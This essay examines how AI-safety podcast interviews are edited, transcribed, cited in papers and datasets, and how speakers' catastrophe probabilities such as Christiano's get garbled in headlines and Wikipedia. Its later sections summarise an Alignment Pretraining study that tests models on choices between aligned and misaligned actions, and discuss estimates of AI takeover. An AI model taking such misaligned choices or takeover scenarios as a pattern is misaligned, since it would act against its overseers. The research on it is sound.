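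When a reader asked for a transcript of an episode of his second podcast, Filan estimated that it would cost about $270 and take two to four hours of his time. He was still a doctoral student, and preferred to put out more episodes with less polish. The reader offered to make the transcript for at most $200, and Filan offered to contribute $30. Then Lightcone, the organisation behind LessWrong, agreed to pay. Whether an episode of a small show has a good transcript may therefore depend on whether somebody asked for one.

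Patel has said little publicly about how he usually makes his transcripts. Every, an online publication that profiled him, reports that he began using AI in post-production before the technology was mature. The electric chairs suggest that software still produces at least the first draft.

The fullest account of this process comes from Rob Wiblin and Keiran Harris, the host and the producer of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, who described it to two students around 2021 in a conversation that 80,000 Hours later released. At the time, guests could see the questions in advance and strike out any they disliked. After the recording, an audio engineer removed filler words and false starts. Harris then cut unproductive questions and moved the most engaging part to the front, even if it came from the third hour. Guests could also read the transcript, cut whatever they wanted, and re-record sections.

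The amount of editing varied enormously. Harris made almost no cuts to the interview with the writer Cal Newport, but some two-hour episodes came from ten or more hours of recording. He was pleased that no listener had ever complained of hearing the edits, though one is audible in the released conversation with the students. One student was there only for the first hour or so, and because the sections were reordered, she disappears, returns and disappears again.

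Wiblin defended giving guests so much control by arguing that people who can cut a remark later don't have to worry, while they are talking, about how somebody might use it against them. He had felt that worry himself as a guest on other shows. Harris added that guests without this protection will always be too careful, because a bad slip could be a disaster while frankness might make the interview only 15% better.

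One worry is that guests will speak frankly and then cut the frank parts. Wiblin more or less accepted this for people who run organisations and have many others to keep happy. He thought anything interesting they said would probably have to be cut, so he preferred to interview them after they had resigned or retired. The worry is weaker for independent researchers, who have less to lose by leaving a remark in.

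For most purposes, a text that the guest has reviewed is better evidence of the guest's position than an unreviewed one, because the guest had a chance to remove careless sentences. But review also makes omissions harder to interpret. If a reviewed interview never mentions a lab's safety record, the host may not have asked about it, or the guest may have answered and then cut the answer.

### What disappears with the ums

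Some tidying makes a transcript easier to read. Bensinger noted that parts of the first Bankless transcript were very hard to follow simply because they still contained so many filler words and false starts. A reader can't hear the change of tone that tells a listener where the real sentence begins.

Editing makes guests seem more certain than they were. Wiblin said that his guests "sound incredibly fluent because it's been edited to a substantial degree", and he worried that listeners compared themselves with the edited version. Editing can also mislead people who use the transcript as evidence, because a long pause that was cut may have been a sign of doubt. But people also pause because they are tired or speaking a second language, so hesitation is not a very good gauge of confidence.

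Cutting non-answers is a bigger loss. Harris, for example, cut guests saying that they didn't really have a good answer. Those moments are dull to listen to, but ten years later it might be useful to know that a leading researcher had no answer to a particular question in 2021.

Editors can easily mistake hedges for padding. In the Bankless Q&A, Yudkowsky credited Paul Christiano with inventing RLHF, the key method behind ChatGPT, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He said he didn't think this had gone through OpenAI, but that he could be mistaken and hadn't checked the history in much detail. He added that somebody might even tell him Christiano had been working at OpenAI at the time, as indeed he had. An editor shortening this passage could have kept the claim about OpenAI and cut the caveats, turning a clearly marked guess into an error.

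Shortening a question can distort the answer too. Harris complained that Wiblin liked to ask two questions at once, such as what a study had found and what the guest wanted to work on next. Ryan Sean Adams of Bankless admitted in the introduction to *Full Transcript* that he had sometimes "peppered" Yudkowsky with many questions at once. A guest who gets two questions often answers only one. The full transcript shows which one the guest skipped, but if an editor trims the question to fit the answer, readers can't tell that the guest skipped anything.

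### A video made from a transcript

Branwen let Patel interview him on the condition that no audio or video of him be released, partly because people had attacked him and his family. They talked for several hours, and the transcript ran to more than 15,000 words after it was rearranged and trimmed and links were added.

Patel wanted a video anyway. After several failed attempts with voice actors, synthetic voices and computer graphics, he acted out the interview with his friend Chris Painter playing Branwen, then replaced Painter with an avatar. "This isn't his voice. This isn't his face. But these are his words," Patel says at the beginning of the video.

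The words in the video are Branwen's, after editing, but the pauses and emphasis are Painter's. If Branwen sounds sure about something, that is because of how Painter chose to read the line. Patel's reactions are a second take. Quite a few viewers complained that the "AI voice" sounded robotic, but the voice was Painter's. The text is the better source for this episode because the video was made from it.

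The version on Branwen's own site has continued to change. In the interview, he said that AI companies were doing as little reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) as they could. A bracketed note now adds that they have since started doing it in earnest. When Patel asked what question he would put to the writer Jorge Luis Borges, Branwen said he didn't want to give a bad answer, but a question now follows in brackets. The site also adjusts old prices for inflation, so the $10 he wasted on catnip in 2015 appears next to $14.36, a figure that presumably neither speaker mentioned.

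These notes are useful to people who want to know what Branwen thinks today, but anyone citing the interview for his views in August 2024 has to leave them out. Only some of them contain a word like "now" or "since" that shows they were added later. The headings can also mislead. One reads "What To Do In Remaining 3 Years Until AGI", but in the passage below it Branwen only calls 2028 a good starting point for his personal planning and explains why little would be lost if that date were wrong.

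### How Patel compiled The Scaling Era

*The Scaling Era* (Stripe Press, 2025) contains excerpts from interviews, although the publisher's page for the book refers to "a series of in-depth interviews". According to American Affairs, Patel and his co-writer Gavin Leech drew on more than a hundred recorded conversations and arranged the excerpts by theme in eight chapters, with about a dozen in each. If a typical transcript has 12,000 words, a hundred of them come to 1.2 million. A 248-page book with generous margins can probably hold less than a tenth of that, although many of the early conversations had nothing to do with AI.

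Each chapter opens with an overview by Patel. The excerpts follow without introducing the speakers, whose biographies are in an appendix. In the part on why models improve predictably with more data and computing power, Dario Amodei of Anthropic says that "we still don't know". His co-founder Jared Kaplan comes next, then Ilya Sutskever, and then Carl Shulman, who turns to biological evolution. Patel interviewed them separately, although the page reads like a panel discussion. None of them is answering the previous speaker, and the order alone doesn't show whether one had seen results that another had not. The same applies to the last chapter, which puts guests' predicted dates for AGI side by side.

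Ordering by theme lets a reader compare several answers to one question without working through dozens of hours of audio. Patel said he saw how his guests' ideas connected only when he read the book. But he and Leech chose which excerpts to put together, so they may have drawn a connection that neither guest had in mind. They also chose the guests, and the selection omits some prominent sceptics.

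The book also explains more than the podcast does. After an episode with the researchers Trenton Bricken and Sholto Douglas, several listeners independently wrote blog posts and made flashcards to explain terms that the speakers had left undefined. The book now prints definitions and background in the margins beside the excerpts, which may be its most useful feature for newcomers. But the definitions are not the speakers' own, so they are weak evidence of what a guest meant by a disputed word such as AGI.

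The wording seems to have changed less. American Affairs reports that Patel cleaned up the speech somewhat, but that many sentences still run on, break off and start again. The book's wording may therefore be closer to the original speech than that of an 80,000 Hours episode, though the book leaves out far more of each conversation.

The book's subtitle describes it as an oral history. Oral historians plan and record interviews and then archive them, so that other people can check how a writer has used them. Patel's published episodes allow much of the same checking, since a reader who doubts an excerpt can usually find the episode and see the date, the full question and what came next. But when the book came out, two of its interviews, including the one with Kaplan, had never been released, so readers had only the excerpts from those.

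## How interviews enter reading lists, papers and datasets

Most people who cite an interview find it somewhere other than the podcast feed. Filan reposts each AXRP transcript on the AI Alignment Forum, a companion site to LessWrong for researchers in the field, and the forum's *AXRP* page collects the posts under a tag. Each entry gives the episode number, topic and guest, so someone looking for work on AI control will find a two-hour conversation listed much like a paper. Readers lose very little this way, because the post includes all the questions and hedges. Only the listing is vague, giving rough dates such as "2y".

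The page sorts episodes by relevance, so a two-year-old episode on singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how neural networks learn, comes first. A much newer one on Google DeepMind's approach to safety comes eleventh. Posting to a forum invites the kind of correction that Garfinkel and Yudkowsky received but doesn't guarantee it, and ten of the first fifteen episodes have no comments.

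Course reading lists have less room, since a single AXRP transcript could use up a student's reading time for the week. An organiser who wants to include one will probably assign an excerpt. Students then get the answer the organiser thought important, possibly without the question that prompted it or a qualification the guest added an hour later. Podcasts also publish reading lists, as both shows that interviewed Garfinkel did, and an organiser could assign those readings instead of the interview.

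### Point-by-point commentary

Some readers first encounter an interview through a blogger's reply to it. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Zvi Mowshowitz goes nearly point by point through a long conversation with Karpathy, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI and Tesla. He explains at the start that the main bullets describe what the speakers said, the nested bullets contain his replies, and anything outside quotation marks is paraphrase. He uses YouTube's section titles instead of timestamps because readers can find passages in the transcript.

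These posts keep more of the conversation than most citations do, since Mowshowitz follows its order and often reports what Patel asked. The exact wording is harder to recover because he puts some remarks in double quotation marks and others in single ones. The remarks in single marks include Karpathy's explanation that he has "15 years of prediction experience and intuition" and that it all averages out to a decade. This reads like a paraphrase in Karpathy's voice, but someone following the stated rule could reasonably copy it as a quotation.

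The section titles can also mislead. One is "AGI Will Blend Into 2% GDP Growth", though Mowshowitz notes that the 2% doesn't come up until the following section. Another is "AGI Is Still a Decade Away", but the first point below it is about a decade of *agents*, meaning AI systems that can work like employees or interns. Mowshowitz wasn't sure whether Karpathy meant agents or full AGI. Ten years seemed very long to Mowshowitz for useful agents, and "slow but less crazy" for full AGI.

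The replies are the main reason to read such a post. For example, Karpathy said that only 10% to 20% of the economy is purely knowledge work. Mowshowitz asked an AI model, which gave an estimate of 30% to 35%, along with a McKinsey finding that 31% of American workers did knowledge work in 2010. The McKinsey figure is a share of workers, not of the economy, so this doesn't refute Karpathy, but it is a good reason to check his figure before repeating it.

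Mowshowitz also disagrees with much of what he summarises. He thinks Karpathy is badly wrong to expect AI to progress at roughly its past rate, and a critic can unintentionally drop a qualification when paraphrasing. The post is a good source for Mowshowitz's objections, but the transcript is a more reliable source for Karpathy's position.

### What papers use interviews for

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) probably makes the most careful use of an interview in a recent paper. It collects 26 anecdotes about AI systems surprising the people who built them. For 16 of these, the researchers involved gave new first-hand accounts. The rest came from papers and public interviews, including David Silver's 2020 appearance on the Lex Fridman Podcast. Silver was in Seoul in 2016 when AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played the champion Lee Sedol, and he described the program's Move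 37. Players learn to make that kind of move on the third or fourth line of the board, but AlphaGo made it on the fifth, and some people thought the operator had made a mistake.

Dharna and colleagues use Silver as a witness, quoting him at length and naming the source. They add a new account from Marc Lanctot, who watched the match from DeepMind's London office. The two witnesses were colleagues, though, and Silver was speaking four years after the match. The quotation doesn't include Fridman's question or a timestamp. It is cited as "Fridman, 2020", so anyone looking for Silver's recollections in the reference list has to know who interviewed him.

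Silver also says the move showed computers being creative. This is a judgement by someone who helped build the program, and having been in Seoul doesn't make him a better authority on what counts as creativity.

Philosophers sometimes have to cite interviews because the people they want to answer have written so little. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) notes that hardly any scholarly publications develop the sceptical position systematically, so it quotes Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute from an April 2024 interview with the newspaper El País. In the quoted sentence, Mitchell describes the belief of Geoffrey Hinton and others that AI systems could get out of control and destroy humanity. The sentence is good evidence of how a sceptic understands Hinton, but a writer should quote Hinton directly for his own view. The paper also mentions Hinton's May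 2023 interview with Amanpour and Company to support the claim that he was leaving Google mainly so that he could criticise it freely, but it cites a press article rather than the recording.

The survey paper *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) relies on structured interviews that Vael Gates conducted with around 100 AI experts about their views on AI risk. Gates found that machine learning researchers prefer technical material written by other machine learning researchers. Because the interviews followed a set of planned questions, answers can be compared across people. This is much harder with podcasts, where hosts ask each guest different questions.

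Citations can also lead readers to the wrong recording. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that the human effort a task requires will keep growing in proportion to the task's size, however good AI agents become, as long as some of the task is new. In discussing what it considers the most likely exception, systems that learn while they work, the paper quotes Ilya Sutskever, by then at Safe Superintelligence, as saying that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people". The in-text citation is dated 2025, but the only Sutskever entry in the reference list is a keynote from December 2024, so readers who follow it will probably watch the wrong talk. The quoted words appear at the top of the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ilya Sutskever* page, and a podcast directory, in its entry *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), dates the episode to 25 November 2025.

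Something similar seems to have happened with Karpathy. *The Novelty Bottleneck* credits him with the estimate that economic growth will stay at about 2%, but cites a blog post of his about verifiability. The Dwarkesh interview, which has a section on 2% growth, isn't in the reference list. The author discloses that Claude Opus 4.6 contributed to the literature search and the drafting, which may explain the mix-up, though people also confuse references without AI.

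Many papers don't cite interviews. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite company reports, blog posts, essays and laws, but none of their first ninety references is labelled a podcast or an interview. They cite a written report on the danger that a small group could use AI to seize power, although AXRP has an episode on the subject. This is consistent with researchers turning to interviews mainly when nothing suitable exists in writing. A single reference list can't establish that, though, and this one comes from a policy paper whose authors had good reason to choose sources that officials would accept.

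### Turning 493 episodes into premises

Wikipedia's table of P(doom) figures reduces an interview to a name and a number. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, tried to keep the reasoning as well. They collected episodes 1 to 493 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026, using official transcripts where available and speech recognition for the rest. Language models separated the guests, extracted what each one said about the risks and impacts of AI, and summarised it. The models then used the summaries to build chains of premises leading to 1,943 conclusions.

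One chain comes from Yann LeCun, who thinks that people overstate the catastrophic risks:

$$(P_{45} + P_{46}) + (P_{47} + P_{48}) \Rightarrow C_4$$

The plus signs join premises that work together, and the arrow leads to the conclusion they support. $P_{45}$ is the premise that AI systems that try to persuade people will have to deal with those people's own AI assistants. $P_{46}$ is that an assistant will block these attempts as a spam filter blocks junk mail. The other two premises are that new technologies have always prompted countermeasures and that breakthroughs spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. The conclusion, $C_4$, is that gradual development and countermeasures can manage the risks.

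The models labelled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement, and compared optimists with pessimists. On existential risk, facts made up 38.6% of the premises but only 19.0% of the basic disagreements. Causal claims and forecasts accounted for about two-thirds of those disagreements. If that is right, experts who argue about extinction mostly agree on how things stand today and disagree about what will happen and why. Koçak and colleagues note that an earlier project, in which opposing experts worked through their differences over several months, reached much the same conclusion. This makes their result less likely to be just an artifact of how the models sorted the premises.

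The dataset identifies the speaker and the episode, which many citations don't, but its labels don't record how sure the speaker sounded. LeCun's four premises, for example, all appear as flat statements. For 76% of the conclusions, the argument includes at least one premise that the models inferred and the speaker never stated. For instance, Roman Yampolskiy's argument that nobody can keep superintelligence under control permanently includes the premise that no complex software has ever run indefinitely without bugs. The dataset correctly marks this premise as implicit, but if a later user drops the mark, Yampolskiy will appear to have said it.

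People who use interviews as sources pay too little attention to their dates. To illustrate the debate about jobs, Koçak and colleagues contrast the investor Ray Dalio (episode 54) with Sam Altman (episode 367). Dalio spoke in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, and Altman in 2023. They might have disagreed less if they had been looking at the same technology.

The chains also can't show how much the host influenced an argument. Pessimistic conclusions rested on slightly more premises than optimistic ones (an average of 5.85 versus 5.47), and Koçak and colleagues suggest that pessimists may have felt they had to argue harder. Fridman may also have asked them more follow-up questions. Checking this would require the transcripts, because the chains contain only the guests' side.

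Two human reviewers checked 200 of the chains. They found no invented content, and neither had reservations about 196 of them. This is reassuring about the extraction, but the format still leaves out some of the source material.

### Test questions for language models

Researchers have also used podcast transcripts to test how AI systems behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models behave badly partly because they are trained on so much text about AI behaving badly. A model first learns to predict huge amounts of text, which is called pretraining, and developers then teach it to be helpful and safe in post-training. Tice and colleagues trained small models from scratch and varied only the material about AI in the pretraining text.

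Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the scenarios used to measure the effect, basing them on the risks discussed in each of a set of AI safety documents. Each scenario ended in a choice between an aligned action and a tempting misaligned one. The set consisted of 53 posts from Anthropic's blog, 33 from Redwood Research's blog, 25 essays by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, 14 transcripts from the 80,000 Hours Podcast, 10 from the Dwarkesh Podcast, and *AI 2027*. Podcast transcripts made up 24 of the 136 documents, or about 18%. Claude produced 2,671 questions from this set and another 1,503 from a textbook.

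The researchers chose these sources as popular AI safety texts, and their selection is about as close to a written canon as the field has. It includes two podcasts alongside research blogs and essays, with no sign that anyone considered speech a lesser source.

For each question, Claude had to return the passage that inspired it, the scenario, the two options and a few topic labels. The format had no place for the speaker, the date or the interviewer's question. One passage begins "If we were really committed" and suggests directing AI labour towards security and doing "a lot of these things you're talking about". This is clearly from a conversation, but it is impossible to tell whether the guest or the host is speaking. The source is also unclear, because the caption above the examples attributes them to the textbook, while the accompanying text attributes them to the articles and transcripts.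 Claude turned the passage into a scenario in which an AI recommends how to divide computing power between safety research and making AI more capable.

This hardly matters for a test, because the scenario isn't presented as a record of what anyone said or believed, so it needs no date or hedge. It would matter if someone later used the passages as a collection of quotations, because Claude sometimes made up parts of them.

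Other language models then wrote documents in which an AI faced a similar choice. For each of the 2,671 questions, they wrote an average of 2,815 documents in which the AI chose well and 2,780 in which it chose badly. A few sentences of conversation could lead to more than 5,000 invented papers, news articles and stories. Nobody generated documents for the textbook questions, so results on those questions show whether what a model learned carries over to new situations. The table gives the share of questions on which each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

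| What the model read about AI | Articles and transcripts | Textbook |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus stories of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, which carried over to the textbook questions. The bad examples made results slightly worse on the questions they matched but not on the others. After identical post-training, and when instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text. Surprisingly, the model trained with extra bad examples also did better than the ordinary one after post-training.

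These models were far smaller than commercial ones, and choosing between two written options is much simpler than acting in the world. The results also don't show the effect of podcasts in particular, because the transcripts shared a category with blogs and essays. They do give some support to the idea that what people publish about AI, which includes transcripts, affects how AI systems behave.

### Podcasts as scholarship

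Researchers have always exchanged ideas informally, in letters and after seminars, and podcasts arguably do this in public. Dharna and colleagues say that anecdotes about AI mostly circulate as cautionary tales and amusing stories and seldom get written up. An interview at least gives others something to cite, though an objection is that nobody has checked it before release.

Some scholars have tried to bring peer review to podcasts. In Canada, Wilfrid Laurier University Press had academics review Hannah McGregor's podcast *Secret Feminist Agenda* a season at a time, and published the reviews with her responses. The reviewers judged finished episodes, so their advice could help mainly with the next season. McGregor later wrote a book about peer review for podcasts, *Podcast or Perish* (2024), with Lori Beckstead and Ian M. Cook.

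This model suits a host presenting her own research better than it suits an alignment interview, because a reviewer can ask an author to revise an argument but can't ask a guest to change an answer already given. A reviewer could still check the transcript against the audio, correct factual errors in notes, and ask the guest whether the text represents their view fairly. Reviewers could do all of this through AXRP's forum posts, but they would have to volunteer.

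Better citations would take less work. APA style, which is common in psychology and the social sciences, lists a podcast episode under the host's name and asks for a timestamp with a direct quotation, which helps readers find the passage in a three-hour episode. Listing the host first makes less sense for interviews, because readers usually want to know what the guest said. A fuller reference would name both host and guest, give the episode number, and identify the transcript the writer used. It would also include the recording date if that differs from the release date.

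Timestamps are easy to find for some shows. Karpathy's website has a machine transcript of the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Ilya Sutskever*, with a time and a link on every line. But its first line misspells the guest's name as "Sotskever", and a version made with a smaller speech model has "Satskeva". It is therefore sensible to find a passage with the transcript and take the wording from the audio. Timestamps are still not fully reliable for audio feeds, because platforms may insert advertisements of different lengths.

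### How one could count interview citations

No well-known count exists of how often alignment papers cite interviews, so claims that podcasts are central or marginal to the literature rest mostly on impressions. A researcher could estimate the share by drawing a random sample of, say, 400 alignment papers from a single year and recording which ones cite at least one interview. If a tenth of them did, the margin of error would be about three percentage points. Counting papers is better than counting references, because a single study that cites hundreds of episodes could inflate a count of references even if most papers cite none.

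Searching the reference lists for the names of shows and hosts would be quick but would miss a lot. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, it would find an essay by Patel, which isn't an interview, and miss the Sutskever interview, which isn't in the reference list. It would also miss Hinton's interview, which the philosophers cite through a press article. Someone would also have to read the papers, and could note whether each citation supports an argument, a fact or a claim about a person's view.

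The overlap between the two methods gives a rough idea of how many citations both have missed. If the search finds $n_1$ citations, the reader finds $n_2$, and $m$ of them are the same, the estimated total is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose the search finds 60 citations and the reader finds 50, with 40 in common. The estimated total is then 75. Together the two methods have found 70 different citations, so about five are probably still missing. The estimate is reliable only if a citation missed by one method is no more likely to be missed by the other. That is doubtful here because both methods could easily miss a mislabelled interview, so the true total would probably be somewhat higher than 75.

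## Probabilities of catastrophe given in conversation

In April 2023, two months after their episode with Yudkowsky, the hosts of Bankless interviewed Paul Christiano. He had left OpenAI in 2021 and was running the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on alignment theory. About nine minutes in, they asked him how likely AI was to end in disaster. He gave 10–20% for one outcome and about 50% for another, and within two weeks news sites were reporting each number as his estimate.

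### Two numbers on Bankless

It isn't entirely clear what the hosts were asking about. Bankless told its newsletter readers that the question concerned "the AI alignment doom scenario". The chapter list of Bankless' *How to Solve AI Alignment with Paul Christiano* (2023) includes "Percentage Likelihood of Death by AI". According to TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?*, the hosts brought up an "Eliezer Yudkowsky doom scenario", in which everybody dies. If people survived under the permanent control of AI systems, that would count as doom in some of these versions but not others.

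Christiano gave separate probabilities for different outcomes. Bove's Fortune article *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’* (2023) quotes him as giving "a 10 to 20% chance of A.I. takeover" with many or most humans dead, and "a 50-50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level. Business Insider's *Ex-OpenAI researcher says there's a 50% chance* (2023) quotes the first figure as "something like a 10-20% chance", but Bove's version lacks the words "something like". The Bankless page has timestamps but no transcript, so readers have to listen to the episode to check which wording is right.

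On 27 April, five days after the episode, Christiano posted a longer written answer. He explained in a comment that he wrote it largely because some people had misinterpreted the numbers he gave on a podcast. In it he estimated a 22% chance of an AI takeover, a 20% chance that more than half of humans die within ten years of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future in the same period.

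These three numbers add up to 88%, but they overlap a great deal. The EA Forum post *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* turns them into diagrams and lists the parts. Of the 22% for takeover, 15 points come from AI systems that people build and 7 from later systems that AI builds. Of the 20% for mass death, 11 points come from a takeover and 9 from other causes, such as more destructive wars. If $T$ is a takeover and $D$ is the death of most humans, then

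$$P(T \text{ or } D) = P(T) + P(D) - P(T \text{ and } D) = 22\% + 20\% - 11\% = 31\%$$

Another 15% covers futures that go wrong in other ways, such as people driving themselves crazy or creating a permanent dystopia. That brings the total to 46%.

The 10–20% that Christiano gave on the podcast matches the 11% in this breakdown for a takeover in which most people die, with some room for takeovers that kill many people but fewer than half. His 50-50 matches the 46% for an irreversibly damaged future. He had probably not changed his mind in those five days. One reader, who put the chance of such a future at 80–90%, had thought Christiano's estimate was closer to 20% than to 50%, and found that they disagreed less than expected.

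The categories still don't cover every outcome. A commenter on *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* imagined an immortal dictator who rules for a thousand years and then loses power. This future is clearly not good, but it isn't an irreversible disaster either, and people asked for a single probability of catastrophe would probably differ on whether to include it.

Christiano asked readers to treat his numbers as having "0.5 significant figures". The phrase has no standard meaning, but he warned, as he had in 2019, that his answers changed from day to day, this time giving 33%, 50% and 66% as examples. The 6 in 46% is therefore useful mainly for checking that the parts add up. He also said that only the 15% for human-built systems had much to do with his day job. He wouldn't recommend deferring to that number, and "definitely wouldn't recommend deferring to anything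 else". That includes the 50%, which made most of the headlines while the 15% made none.

The comments also show how much an estimate can depend on its assumptions. A reader thought takeover was almost certain unless society changed course. Christiano replied that his 15% would rise to about 50% if nobody tried to prevent takeover, so quoting the 50% without that condition more than triples his estimate. He wasn't sure that "no effort" was a coherent scenario, since it is hard to separate voluntary measures from regulation, or either of them from ordinary product development.

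### The headlines of 3 May

Two of the best-known reports came out on the same day, six days after Christiano's written answer, and neither mentions it. *ChatGPT creator says there’s 50% chance AI ends in ‘doom’* (Cuthbertson, 2023), published in the Independent, leads with the 50% figure and leaves out the 10–20%. It begins by saying that Christiano saw a significant chance of "the destruction of humanity", which is only part of what he meant by doom.

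Cuthbertson also quotes a remark by Christiano that explains why the larger number is so high. Christiano expected perhaps a year between impressive AI systems and much faster change, so he said "a lot of things may feel like AI problems" because they happen soon after people build AI. The 50% therefore includes wars and dystopias that come soon after AI, even if no AI system seizes power. Readers who hadn't seen the written breakdown would have had trouble working this out.

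Bove put the 10–20% in the headline and both numbers in the article. Business Insider put 50% in its headline and 10–20% in the summary directly beneath it. TechRadar credited Business Insider for the story and used the 50%, so its readers got the podcast remark third-hand. None of the headline numbers was made up, but someone who saw the Fortune and Independent headlines side by side could reasonably have concluded that one was wrong or that Christiano had contradicted himself.

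### Christiano's numbers in 2026

In September 2026, Christiano joined the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across OpenAI. *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) warned of a "meaningful risk" that AI would soon lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control, and gave numbers for that risk in a footnote. Two months later he gave the Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) and *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026) both quote the lectures. The following week he appeared on the Dwarkesh Podcast, and Patel (2026) published the episode with a transcript as *Paul Christiano*.

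| Occasion | What might happen | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| September, written | Irreversible loss of control within one year | 4% |
| September, written | The same within three years | 15% |
| November, lecture | AI takeover within three years, if developers go as fast as possible | "something like a coin flip" |
| November, lecture | Within a year, misaligned AI stops you from living normally, because you are dead, enslaved or affected by collateral damage | "maybe 20 percent" |
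| November, podcast | AI takeover within one year | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |

Christiano's podcast answer could be his September answer in different words, although the first and last rows look as if his estimate more than doubled in ten weeks. People who work with very rough probabilities tend to think in ratios, and by ratio 4% is more like 10% than like 1%, because it is four times 1% while 10% is only two and a half times 4%. The dividing line is then $\sqrt{1 \times 10}$, or about 3.2%. If Christiano was thinking of plain differences, the line is at 5.5%, and 4% is closer to 1%.

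Christiano may well have become more worried all the same. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) has a section on what changed his view, which mentions hundreds of mathematical results from AI systems in about a month. The written number may also have been cautious. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* thought that Christiano had softened his tone because he was becoming a director. The 4% and the "10% rather than 1%" are therefore poor evidence of how much his opinion changed between September and November.

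The press had trouble reporting the conditions and deadlines. Constantin shortened "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" to "about 10%", though the article quotes the full sentence near the top. Wilkins opens with coin-toss odds over "the next year or so", but according to Wells the estimate covered three years and applied only if development continued as fast as possible. EconoTimes, a much smaller outlet, included both the period and the condition in its headline, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026).

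Commentators who know the field can also merge two estimates. Christiano told Patel that the risk would be significantly more than 10% if developers moved at full speed without precautions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarised this as more than 10% if "we do not significantly slow down", and added that not slowing down seemed likely. The summary is fair to that estimate but omits the sentence before it, in which Christiano gave his estimate for the course he actually expected. Mowshowitz printed both sentences directly below his summary, so readers could see the difference.

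A remark without any number in it caused a different problem. Christiano told the Toronto audience that for most people in the room, "the most likely reason they will die is because of an AI accident". Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, stayed close to this wording, but the subtitle chosen by Wells was that AI will "probably kill most of us". This doesn't follow. Suppose, to invent some figures, that a listener has a 25% chance of dying in an AI accident, 20% of dying of heart disease, 18% of dying of cancer, and smaller chances of dying of many other things. An AI accident is then the most likely cause of death, and the listener will probably die of something else. (Gibbs and Wells also disagree about whether the first lecture was on a Tuesday or a Monday. It is on YouTube.)

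### Wikipedia's table

As of December 2026, Christiano's row in Wikipedia's table of P(doom) estimates included none of the 2026 figures. It lists 50%, dated 3 May 2023, when Cuthbertson's article appeared. A note gives Christiano's written figures and mentions that they partly overlap, which is more detail than most of the headlines gave. But the note describes one of the figures as the chance of human extinction, whereas Christiano meant the chance that more than half of humanity would die.

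The table lists 39 people. For 15 of them, the source is a recording or transcript of a conversation, and four of those 15 come from Doom Debates. At least two more rows depend on conversations indirectly: Christiano's cites an article in the Independent about his Bankless interview, and Roman Yampolskiy's cites an article about his interview with Lex Fridman. Fridman is also listed, at 10%, a figure he gave while interviewing Sundar Pichai of Google. Most of the other rows cite news articles, posts on X or blog posts.

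Nine rows of the table have no date, and one has the wrong date. The table dates Shane Legg's estimate of about 5–50% to May 2025, but it comes from a written question-and-answer session in May 2011, when DeepMind, which he co-founded, was a little-known start-up. Whoever added the row probably entered the date they looked up the page.

The people in the table are also answering different questions. Evan Hubinger's figure of over 10% is for human extinction within a decade, and Yampolskiy's 99.9% or more is for the next hundred years. Geoffrey Irving's 50% applies only if somebody builds superintelligence. These details are in the notes, but the column that readers compare has only the percentages.

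Some of the table's entries aren't really estimates. Holden Karnofsky, a former head of Open Philanthropy, is listed at 10–90%. In the cited passage, he wrote that if transformative AI arrives very soon, he doesn't have much sympathy for anyone who puts the odds of a takeover below 10% or above 90%. That is a view about how confident other people should be. Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis are each listed at ">0%", based on their comments that the risk is "big enough to take seriously" and "worth researching really carefully". Neither comment contains a number, though both presumably imply one above zero.

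Dario Amodei's row shows how a vague outcome can come to be treated as a specific one. The row gives 10–25%, dated September 2025, but the article it cites from that month has only the upper figure, for things going "really, really badly". The range had already appeared in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) as the chance that AI "could destroy humanity", which is a narrower outcome. In September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quoted Amodei's words but listed his 25% next to estimates of human extinction by Hubinger and Geoffrey Hinton.

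### What Buterin's two numbers imply

If someone gives two probabilities for related events, a reader can check whether they fit together. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, did so on Doom Debates in August 2025. He put his P(doom) at about 12% and the chance of human extinction by 2050 at 9% or more. Extinction by 2050 is one form of doom, so the second number can't be larger than the first, and it isn't. Dividing one by the other shows what Buterin seems to think doom would look like:

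$$P(\text{extinction by 2050} \mid \text{doom}) = \frac{P(\text{extinction by 2050})}{P(\text{doom})} \geq \frac{9\%}{12\%} = 75\%$$

In other words, if AI causes a catastrophe, there is at least a three-in-four chance that it kills everyone by 2050. That leaves no more than three percentage points for later extinction, permanent AI rule over people who are still alive, and anything else that might count as doom.

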